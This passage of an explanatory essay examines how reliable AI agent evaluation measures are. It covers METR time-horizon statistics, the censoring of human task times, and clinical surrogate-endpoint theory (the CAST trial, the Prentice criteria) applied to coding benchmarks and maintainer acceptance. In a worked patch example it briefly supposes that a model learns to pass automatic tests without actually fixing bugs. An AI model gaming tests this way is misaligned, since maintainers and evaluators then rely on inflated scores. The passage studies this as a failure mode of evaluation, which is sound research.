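Repeated runs can supply the missing information. In the example with two kinds of task, suppose the agent attempts each four-hour task twice. Both runs succeed on 45% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, or 22% overall. A single run on eight-hour tasks has the same success rate, because with a constant hazard, two four-hour runs are as risky as one eight-hour run.

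If the hazard rose within each task, an agent that reached the second half of an eight-hour task would be more likely to fail there than in the first half. The chance that two four-hour runs both succeed would then be higher than the chance that one eight-hour run succeeds. If the hazard fell, it would be lower.

Zhao turns this into a general formula. Squaring the chance of success doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as multiplying the length of the task by 2^(1/k). If S(t) is the success rate for one run, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

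S(2^(1/k) × t).

For a horizon curve with β = 0.8, single runs succeed half the time on tasks of length h, whatever k is. Pairs of runs give different results:

| Hazard within a task | k | Both runs succeed at length h | Task length at which one run does equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 33% | 2.4 × h |
| Constant | 1 | 36% | 2 × h |
| Rises | 2 | 43% | 1.4 × h |

Zhao's fitted values for GPT-5 on TH1.1 imply that both runs succeed about 44% of the time on tasks at the model's 50% horizon, which is close to the bottom row.

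*The reliability gap* (Merlet Echavarría, October 2026) used the same data to find the task length at which all four runs succeed together half the time. Across AI models, this length was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

### Results from METR's runs

Zhao applied the test to both public releases of METR's run data. The original release, TH1.0, has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and TH1.1 has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The two releases share 155 tasks, so the test on TH1.1 is not an independent replication.

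Zhao estimates 1/k, with 95% confidence intervals from resampling whole families of related tasks. An interval entirely below 1 points to a rising hazard, and one entirely above 1 points to a falling hazard. None of the intervals in the main analyses was entirely above 1. Zhao notes that the analyses therefore did not detect a falling hazard, but do not rule one out.

The evidence for a rising hazard comes from the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many had an interval entirely below 1:

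| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row matters because runs started together may share a server fault or behave almost identically. They would then agree more often than independent runs, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao found no sign of extra agreement within batches, but the test was weak. It detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations. The correlation would have to be at least 0.26 in TH1.1 and 0.57 in TH1.0 to explain away the result for any of the leading models.

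The last row shows the most serious weakness. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also change. Across all eligible models in TH1.1, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the tasks that had measured human times, and 0.98 with only those that had estimated times. Zhao could not establish why the estimates differed. Random errors in the human times would normally push 1/k upwards, so they are unlikely to have made the hazard appear to rise.

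The test also assumes that the horizon curve is logistic and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. If difficulty affects which tasks get repeated runs, that effect must be the same at every task length. Zhao warns against dropping tasks that every model solves or that no model solves, which benchmark designers might do to save money. In simulations, dropping these tasks raised 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, which could hide a rising hazard.

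Even if all these assumptions hold, the result has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work, for instance because errors build up. Or longer tasks may be harder from the start, with difficulty growing faster than human time. To read k as a hazard within a run, we have to assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is like a one-hour task. We can't test this with METR's data because each task has only one length.

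I would be more persuaded by an experiment that ran agents several times on the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same tasks. Zhao proposes this kind of design and suggests planting errors to test whether early mistakes cause the later failures.

### When failed human attempts disappear

The human times also have a censoring problem, because METR leaves out failed attempts. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the TH1.1 tasks, too few people succeeded or METR had no valid measurements, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

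Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours, and a fourth gives up after six. The geometric mean of the three successes is 2.9 hours. The fourth person would have needed more than six hours, so the mean for all four is at least 3.5 hours. Leaving out the failure makes the task look shorter, so an agent that solves it gets credit for a shorter task.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in November with the failed attempts included. This raised time horizons by between 28% and 47%, but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how long they take to double. If a model's horizon rises from five hours to seven and its successor's from 10 to 14, the successor's horizon is still twice as long.

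Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A larger risk is that the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than the experts they were meant to represent. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. That bias and the missing failures at least partly offset each other.

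ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the hardest tasks would look too short relative to the others. Newer models' horizons depend most on those tasks, so this could change the doubling time as well.

### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Under METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the formula's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data. All the models share one spline, so it converts human time to difficulty for AI.

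The conversion was close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 20-minute task was barely harder for AI than a three-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch also fits poorly with the survival reading, which would imply that an agent rarely fails between minutes 2 and 30 of a task and then starts failing again. More likely, the suite's tasks in this range happen to be about equally hard.

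On all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, the new curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were almost the same.

The 80% horizon is more sensitive to how it is defined. According to Zhao, a February 2026 analysis by Jonas Moss found that it changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a typical task of a given length or the average over all tasks of that length. Anyone who quotes an 80% horizon should say which one they mean.

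Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't involve human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to how models rank on these tasks than to how long a task, in human hours, they can handle.

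### The top of the scale

Time horizons become unreliable when an agent solves most of the longest tasks. Suppose a suite has eight tasks that take 16 hours, and an agent solves five of them. With β fixed at 0.8, these tasks alone would imply a horizon of about 30 hours. If the agent solved one more, the estimate would rise to 63 hours. A real fit also uses the shorter tasks, but if the agent solves nearly all of them, they add little information about where its success rate would fall to 50%.

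TH1.1 reached this point in early 2026, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. METR added its 16-hour warning in May, along with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

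Changing the task suite can also change the estimates. When METR replaced TH1.0 with TH1.1, it re-estimated 14 models, and the new values were generally within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide enough to allow large changes. In Zhao's fits, the four leading models that appear in both releases have horizons 1.7 to 2.2 times longer on TH1.1. A trend that combined old models measured on one suite with new models measured on another could include a jump of this size caused only by the change of suite.

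TH2 extends the scale, but according to Faisal, most of its human times are estimates. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra therefore depends heavily on how well experts can guess the length of tasks that nobody has timed. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data stop at about 30 hours, see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relation between human time and difficulty continues for longer tasks. The relation could flatten again, and a fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal the change.

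METR also added tasks that need judgement and have no automatic check. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR staff found none of the designs good enough to use, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

Horizons may be much shorter on real work. Faisal describes an analysis by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published. Naam's adjusted estimates of the 80% horizon on real tasks were about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly five and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The exact ratios are uncertain because the 80% horizon is the less stable of METR's two measures, but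 curve fitting alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

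## Surrogate endpoints and the Prentice criteria

METR's time horizon is interesting mainly because it might predict how well agents do real work, which takes much longer to measure. Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome it replaces the true endpoint. They use surrogates because the true endpoint is often rare or takes years to occur. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gives some typical trial sizes, taken from a 1989 paper:

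| Condition | True endpoint | Trial needed | Surrogate | Trial needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Death | 4,000 patients, 5 years | Reopened coronary artery | 200 patients, 90 minutes |
| Heart attack | Death | 4,000 patients, 5 years | Share of blood pumped out per beat | 30 patients, 2–4 weeks |
| Stroke | Stroke | 25,000 patients, 5 years | Blood pressure | 200 patients, 1–2 years |

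Doctors can measure each of these surrogates in every patient, but a mortality trial needs thousands of patients to record enough deaths, because most patients survive.

### The CAST trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. Hundreds of thousands of patients a year took these drugs before anyone had shown that they saved lives, according to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*

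The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. By March 1989, one of three drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and the researchers had randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients in whom treatment had improved the surrogate. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

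| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, so the death rate was 2.4 times as high on the drugs. Many later accounts, including the one by DeMets and colleagues, say the drugs tripled the death rate, which is slightly too high.

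*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that earlier pharmaceutical company data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the problem. Without a randomized placebo group, it is easy to blame extra deaths among heart patients on their disease.

### Prentice's definition

*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989), published a few months before the CAST results, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A measure is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatments differ on that measure is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. A measure that qualifies for one set of treatments may not qualify for another. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to be one in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol.

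Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate (in this section, not the survival function) and T the true endpoint, and let f stand for a probability distribution. Statisticians usually check the definition with four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
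4. Given the surrogate, the true endpoint is independent of the treatment: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists four criteria. Only the third and fourth were Prentice's own operational criteria.

The fourth condition is the central one. If it holds, the treatment can change the true endpoint only by changing the surrogate. For endpoints that happen at a particular time, Prentice's condition is that the hazard of the true event at time t must be the same under every treatment among patients with the same surrogate history up to t.

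A short window is a surrogate for a longer one. Prentice considers using deaths in the first two years in place of deaths over a whole study. This is valid if the death rate after two years doesn't depend on the treatment. Similarly, failures within 10 steps can stand in for failures within 100 steps if the agents that get past step 10 have the same hazard from then on. The two agents in the recovery model don't meet this condition, because the difference between their hazards keeps growing after step 10.

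### Patches that pass the tests

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a coding model writes patches that a project's maintainers would accept. Human review is slow, so the evaluator uses automatic tests as a surrogate. 50% of an old model's patches pass the tests. The maintainers would accept 60% of the patches that pass and 10% of those that fail, so they would accept 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% overall.

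A new model passes the tests 80% of the time. If the fourth criterion holds, the acceptance rates of 60% and 10% also apply to the new model, so 50% of its patches are acceptable (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%). With a pass-or-fail surrogate, the change in the outcome is the change in the pass rate times the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 30 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 15 points.

Now suppose only 35% of the new model's passing patches are acceptable, perhaps because it has learned to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

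| Per 100 patches | Old model | New model, same acceptance rates | New model, worse passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Pass and are acceptable | 30 | 48 | 28 |
| Fail but are acceptable | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Acceptable in total | 35 | 50 | 30 |

In the last column, the pass rate has risen by 30 points, but the share of acceptable patches has fallen by five. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

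Checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem, because the new model's passing patches are still 3.5 times as likely to be acceptable as its failing ones. But about 41% of its passing patches would have to be acceptable for it to match the old model overall.

The same thing happened in the Normal Hematocrit trial (Fleming and Powers, 2012, *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*). In the trial, 1,233 patients with kidney failure received a standard or high dose of a drug that raises hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. In both groups, patients with higher hematocrit were less likely to die, with about a 30% lower risk for each ten points. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly by causing blood clots.

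When a surrogate has more than two possible values, it can also change without any effect on the outcome, even if the fourth criterion holds. Suppose an automatic reviewer grades patches as poor, fair or good, and maintainers accept 20%, 50% and 80% of them, whichever model wrote them. If one model's patches are 10% poor, 60% fair and 30% good, and another's are 30% poor, 20% fair and 50% good, the grades differ but maintainers accept 56% of patches from each model. These proportions come from a counterexample by Buyse and Molenberghs. Prentice rules out such exact cancellation with an extra assumption, which he considers usually harmless.

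### Why correlation is not enough

Fleming and Powers summarize the problem as "a correlate does not a surrogate make." For example, cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't, but the treatment may not be the reason, because stronger patients may be more likely both to respond and to survive. Similarly, agents that pass an early check may be more likely to finish a task only because the task is easy, in which case helping an agent past the check would not help it finish.

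A surrogate can also be a by-product of the disease. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But raising the count with a drug late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood affects both the count and the risk of infection.

Surrogates can miss benefits as well as harms. In a trial of interferon gamma for children with an inherited immune disorder, the drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well the children's cells killed bacteria. The researchers had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint, which would have hidden the drug's benefit.

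The time of measurement matters too. Two drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack, reteplase and alteplase, restored full blood flow in these shares of patients:

| Time after treatment was assigned | Reteplase | Alteplase |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 27% | 39% |
| 60 minutes | 51% | 37% |
| 90 minutes | 60% | 45% |

Reteplase looks better than alteplase when blood flow is measured at 60 or 90 minutes. In a later trial of 15,000 patients, however, deaths within 30 days were nearly equal, at 7.43% with reteplase and 7.22% with alteplase. Reteplase's slower start may have cancelled out its later advantage, but nobody knew how much blood flow a patient needed, or how soon.

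### Why the fourth criterion is hard to verify

Buyse and Molenberghs applied the criteria to a trial of interferon alpha in 190 patients with macular degeneration. The surrogate was the loss of at least two lines of vision on an eye chart by six months, and the true endpoint was the loss of at least three lines by one year. The drug roughly doubled the odds of both. When they adjusted for the surrogate, the drug's odds ratio for the true endpoint fell from 1.93 to 1.44 and was no longer statistically significant.

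The surrogate therefore seems to meet all four criteria, but in a trial this small, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a considerable remaining effect. A large trial makes it easier to reject a bad surrogate, but no trial can prove that the remaining effect is exactly zero.

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. If β is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is

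1 − βₛ/β.

The proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate equals 1 if the surrogate captures the whole effect. For the eye trial it was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75, which excludes 1 and so would have shown that the surrogate did not capture the whole effect. Freedman and colleagues' own example, a cholesterol drug tested on 3,806 men, gave an estimate of 0.50 and an interval of 0.07 to 5.91.

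They also calculated how often a trial could confirm a perfect surrogate. If the treatment's effect on the true endpoint is twice its standard error, just enough to be significant, the chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half the effect is at most 39% in the cases they considered. The chance rises to 92% if the effect is four times its standard error, but there is little need for a surrogate when a trial already shows such a clear effect on the true endpoint.

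Despite its name, the proportion explained can be negative or greater than 1. In the patch example, the higher pass rate would have added 15 points at the old acceptance rates, but the lower quality of passing patches subtracted 20. The total effect is −5 points and the effect adjusted for the pass rate is −20, so the proportion explained is 1 − (−20)/(−5) = −3. If we compare the models at the old pass rate of 50% instead of the new rate of 80%, the adjusted effect is −12.5 points and the proportion explained is −1.5.

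Freedman and colleagues would have stopped before this calculation, because their procedure first checks whether the treatment's effect depends on the surrogate. Here, switching to the new model lowers the acceptance rate by 25 points among passing patches and doesn't change it among failing ones, so no single adjusted effect describes both. That check wouldn't always prevent strange values, though. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports a proportion of 1.34 in ovarian cancer trials, even though the treatment's effect didn't vary significantly with the surrogate.

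### Principal stratification

The fourth criterion can also fail when nothing is wrong with the surrogate, because the treatment affects which patients end up in each surrogate group. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) warn that conditioning on the observed value of an intermediate variable has no valid causal interpretation unless that value is essentially random, given the treatment and the patients' other characteristics.

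Suppose a different new model passes the tests on all 50 tasks that the old model passed and on 30 harder ones:

| Tasks | Number | Acceptable patches, old model | Acceptable patches, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models pass | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the new model passes | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| Neither passes | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 44 |

The new model is at least as good on every group of tasks. But only 42 of its 80 passing patches (52.5%) are acceptable, compared with 60% for the old model, so the fourth criterion fails. The new model's rate is lower because its passing patches include those for the 30 harder tasks.

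Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin addressed this problem in 2002 with principal stratification. They group patients by the surrogate results each would have under both treatments, just as the table's rows group tasks. The treatment can't change which group a patient belongs to, so comparing treatments within a group is a fair test of their effects. According to *Informed decision‐making*, one of their requirements for a valid surrogate is causal necessity, which means the treatment can affect the true endpoint only if it also affects the surrogate.

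The tests satisfy this requirement at the group level in the table above, because the number of acceptable patches changes only in the middle row. They fail it in the surrogate paradox. If the new model in that example passes every task that the old one passed, both models pass those 50 tasks. The old model produced 30 acceptable patches on them, but the new one has only 28 among all its passing patches. The new model must therefore have produced fewer acceptable patches on those 50 tasks, even though their test results stayed the same.

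A change in a good surrogate should also predict some effect on the outcome, as *Hard, harder, hardest* explains. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens developed a way to measure how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the clinical endpoint.

As with ICH's principal stratum strategy, medical researchers need assumptions to estimate which patients belong to which group, but evaluators can find out which group each task belongs to by running both models on it several times. To use the method on patches, evaluators also need people to review both models' patches.

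### Comparing effects across many trials

An evaluator can apply all these methods to a single trial, but one trial is a weak basis for predicting the next. In the patch example, a 30-point rise in the surrogate came with a 5-point drop in the outcome. With only this comparison, an evaluator would have to guess how much the outcome would change with a 10-point rise in the surrogate for another pair of models.

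Buyse and colleagues therefore use many trials. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and on the true endpoint, βᵢ. They then measure how well αᵢ predicts βᵢ across the trials. A trial-level R² of 1 would mean that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, while 0 would mean that it has no predictive value. A separate, individual-level R² measures how closely the two endpoints agree for individual patients after allowing for treatment. Molenberghs reports these values:

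| Disease | Surrogate | True endpoint | Individual-level R² | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 0.89 | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) |
| Macular degeneration | Sight at six months | Sight at one year | 0.48 | 0.69 (0.52–0.86) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 0.57 | 0.57 (0.41–0.72) |

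Even if researchers knew the effect on the surrogate exactly, the standard deviation of their prediction error would be √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the effects on the true endpoint across trials. This factor is about a quarter for ovarian cancer and two-thirds for colorectal cancer. To make these predictions usable, Molenberghs describes the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the true endpoint.

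Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, so they treated the hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units, for a total of 50. All four trials compared the same two drug combinations. The high R² is therefore good evidence that progression-free survival works as a surrogate for those drugs in different hospitals, but not that it would work for a new type of drug.

A surrogate that works well for one type of drug can fail for another. Cholesterol levels predicted the benefits of statins. Adding torcetrapib to a statin improved cholesterol levels further, but the trial ended early because more of the patients taking torcetrapib died. According to Fleming and Powers, the drug may have done harm by raising blood pressure.

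Blood pressure is one of the best-supported surrogates. Researchers needed studies with 500,000 patients in total to validate it, and they checked it separately for several classes of drug. It predicted effects on stroke very well, heart attacks and deaths less well, and heart failure poorly, so even this surrogate is valid only for some outcomes.

Agreement between the two effects also doesn't prove that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does. In the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the statistician Thomas Fleming points out that a treatment's unmeasured benefits and harms may cancel out. A similar treatment without the unmeasured benefits could be harmful even if it had the same effect on the surrogate.

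### Cancer surrogates and survival

Cancer surrogates generally have a poor record. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducted for cancer drugs. Only one found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival.

DeMets and colleagues discuss 24 randomized trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Across the trials, effects on survival had a correlation of 0.57 with effects on tumour response and 0.42 with effects on progression-free survival. The confidence intervals for these correlations are wide, at 0.23 to 0.89 and 0.04 to 0.81. The corresponding R² values are about 0.32 and 0.18. The true relationships may be somewhat stronger, because these were mid-stage trials, which are usually small, and the random error in small trials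 weakens the measured correlation.

DeMets and colleagues suggest that the surrogates miss the drugs' longer-term effects. They prefer to measure how long each patient's tumour stays under control, counting patients who never respond as zero. If a drug doubles both the share of patients who respond and the length of their responses, this measure rises fourfold.

Recurrence of colon cancer after surgery has been a much better surrogate for survival. In 18 trials, treatments that delayed or prevented recurrence improved survival in proportion. But death follows recurrence so soon in this disease that using recurrence as the endpoint saves only a modest amount of time, and Fleming concludes that surrogates tend to work best where they are least needed.

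### When waiting is costly

Surrogates are most justified when a serious disease has no good treatment, because patients may die while researchers wait for a definitive result. The AIDS epidemic created pressure to use them in the 1980s and 1990s. CD4 counts had limited value as a surrogate, but viral load was more useful. Fleming considers viral load probably reliable if a treatment keeps the virus undetectable for a year in patients with very low CD4 counts.

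The FDA's accelerated approval programme allows a drug to be sold if its effect on a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, then requires the manufacturer to confirm the benefit in another trial. This is a sensible compromise if the second trial happens and the FDA acts on the result. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA approved eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease in 2016 because of a small increase in a muscle protein, then approved three similar drugs on the same basis. No completed study has confirmed a clinical benefit for any of them.

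Surrogate trials also provide less evidence about safety because they are smaller and shorter. Fleming and Powers point out that this makes it harder to decide whether a side effect is acceptable, since doctors must weigh a known harm against a benefit nobody has directly measured.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the Prentice criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice." They are still useful for finding out how a surrogate could fail. Before relying on automatic tests, an evaluator can ask how a new model might raise its pass rate without writing better patches, then have people review a sample of passing patches from the new model and the one it is being compared with.

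The amount of evidence an evaluator needs also depends on what happens if the surrogate is wrong. A developer with 20 versions of an agent might use a quick test to choose five for week-long runs. If a bad version is among the five, the long runs will probably expose it. If the best version is rejected, the developer may never find out, so it is worth including one or two rejected versions in the long runs.

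## Early and automatic measures as surrogates in agent evaluations

Most agent evaluations report a surrogate because measuring the outcome that matters would take expert reviewers, very long runs or months of observation. The table applies the Prentice criteria to five common surrogates.

| Surrogate | True endpoint | Treatment | Most doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Maintainers accept the work | New model | Passing patches are equally acceptable whichever model wrote them |
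| Milestones reached | Agent reaches the final goal | New model or harness | Agents with the same milestone score are equally likely to finish |
| Success on short tasks | Success on long tasks | New model | Agents that do equally well on short tasks do equally well on long ones |
| Coding activity | Software released and used | AI coding tool | The same activity leads to as many releases with the tool as without it |
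| Benchmark score | Effect at work | New model | A higher score predicts a larger effect |

For benchmark scores, the main doubt is about the third criterion, because few studies have measured effects in the workplace. For the other measures, the main doubt is about the fourth, which requires that the treatment change the true endpoint only by changing the surrogate.

### Tests passed and patches accepted

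METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge.

| Problem found by reviewers | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
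|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were informative about core functionality but little else. They couldn't predict acceptance in this sample, because no patch was acceptable, but they did predict how much work remained. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed and 42 minutes across all 15 patches, which implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. Only four patches passed, though, and zero acceptable patches out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%.

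In March, METR (2026) published a larger comparison with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know which patches were written by humans, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below scores on the benchmark's automated tests after this adjustment (standard error 2.7), and 35 points below without it.

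The two gaps together imply that the models' patches passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted them on about 23%, or roughly 40% of the passing patches. The human patches all passed the tests, and maintainers accepted 68% of them. Acceptance among passing patches therefore depended on who wrote them, which violates the fourth criterion. METR cautions that this is not a fair comparison of people and agents, because human developers usually revise their work after feedback and the agents had one attempt.

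Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the gap is the same for each of them. METR converted both measures into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

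GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The individual estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. METR considers only the large overall gap robust.

The tests can also miss an improvement. Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 issues and Opus 4 on 60, but METR found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote better-quality code. It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference was only 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available when they came out.

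Tests also sometimes reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because developers write them to check one specific change, not every valid solution. This seems to have been a small problem in METR's sample, where maintainers found a valid patch among those the tests rejected for only 1 of 27 issues.

An agent's own tests are an even weaker surrogate. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to write a test that would expose a known bug. The agents could check that the test failed on the buggy code, but not that it would pass once the bug was fixed. Of 722 tests that failed on the buggy code, only 208 (29%) also passed after the real fix, gave the same result when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change to the buggy code.

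Yan and colleagues then had language models read each run and rate the quality of the work. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the ratings identified the good tests. Ratings from the largest judge, which has 32 billion parameters, raised AUC by 0.05 over a prediction based on the result of the visible check and the cost of the run. Four smaller judges added no detectable improvement. Simple counts, such as the number of files the agent had read, provided most of the largest judge's improvement. Giving the largest judge the result of the visible check raised the AUC of its ratings alone by 0.10, so a judge can appear accurate partly by repeating a result the evaluator already has.

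### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' judgement into an automatic grader. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the grading criteria, which took more than 40 hours per task. Some criteria are "blockers", which check for problems that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets.

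In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through it and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was identical, so the patch would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function writes, each long warning would be split between two places, and the maintainer had made this a reason to block the patch.

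Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in the launch results, at 45.5%.

FrontierCode's grading is a much better surrogate than tests alone, but still a surrogate, because no maintainer looks at each patch. One of its checks requires the agent's tests to fail on the original code. Most of the poor tests in Yan and colleagues' study also met this condition, but FrontierCode has other checks to catch such tests. Lu and colleagues report that the benchmark has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, though they also give 81% as the reduction in all grading errors.

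METR's method could be used to test the claim that a maintainer would approve any patch that meets the criteria. Maintainers would judge a sample of patches without seeing the grades. Their judgments are unlikely to match the grades perfectly, however good the criteria are, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

### Milestones reached and the final goal

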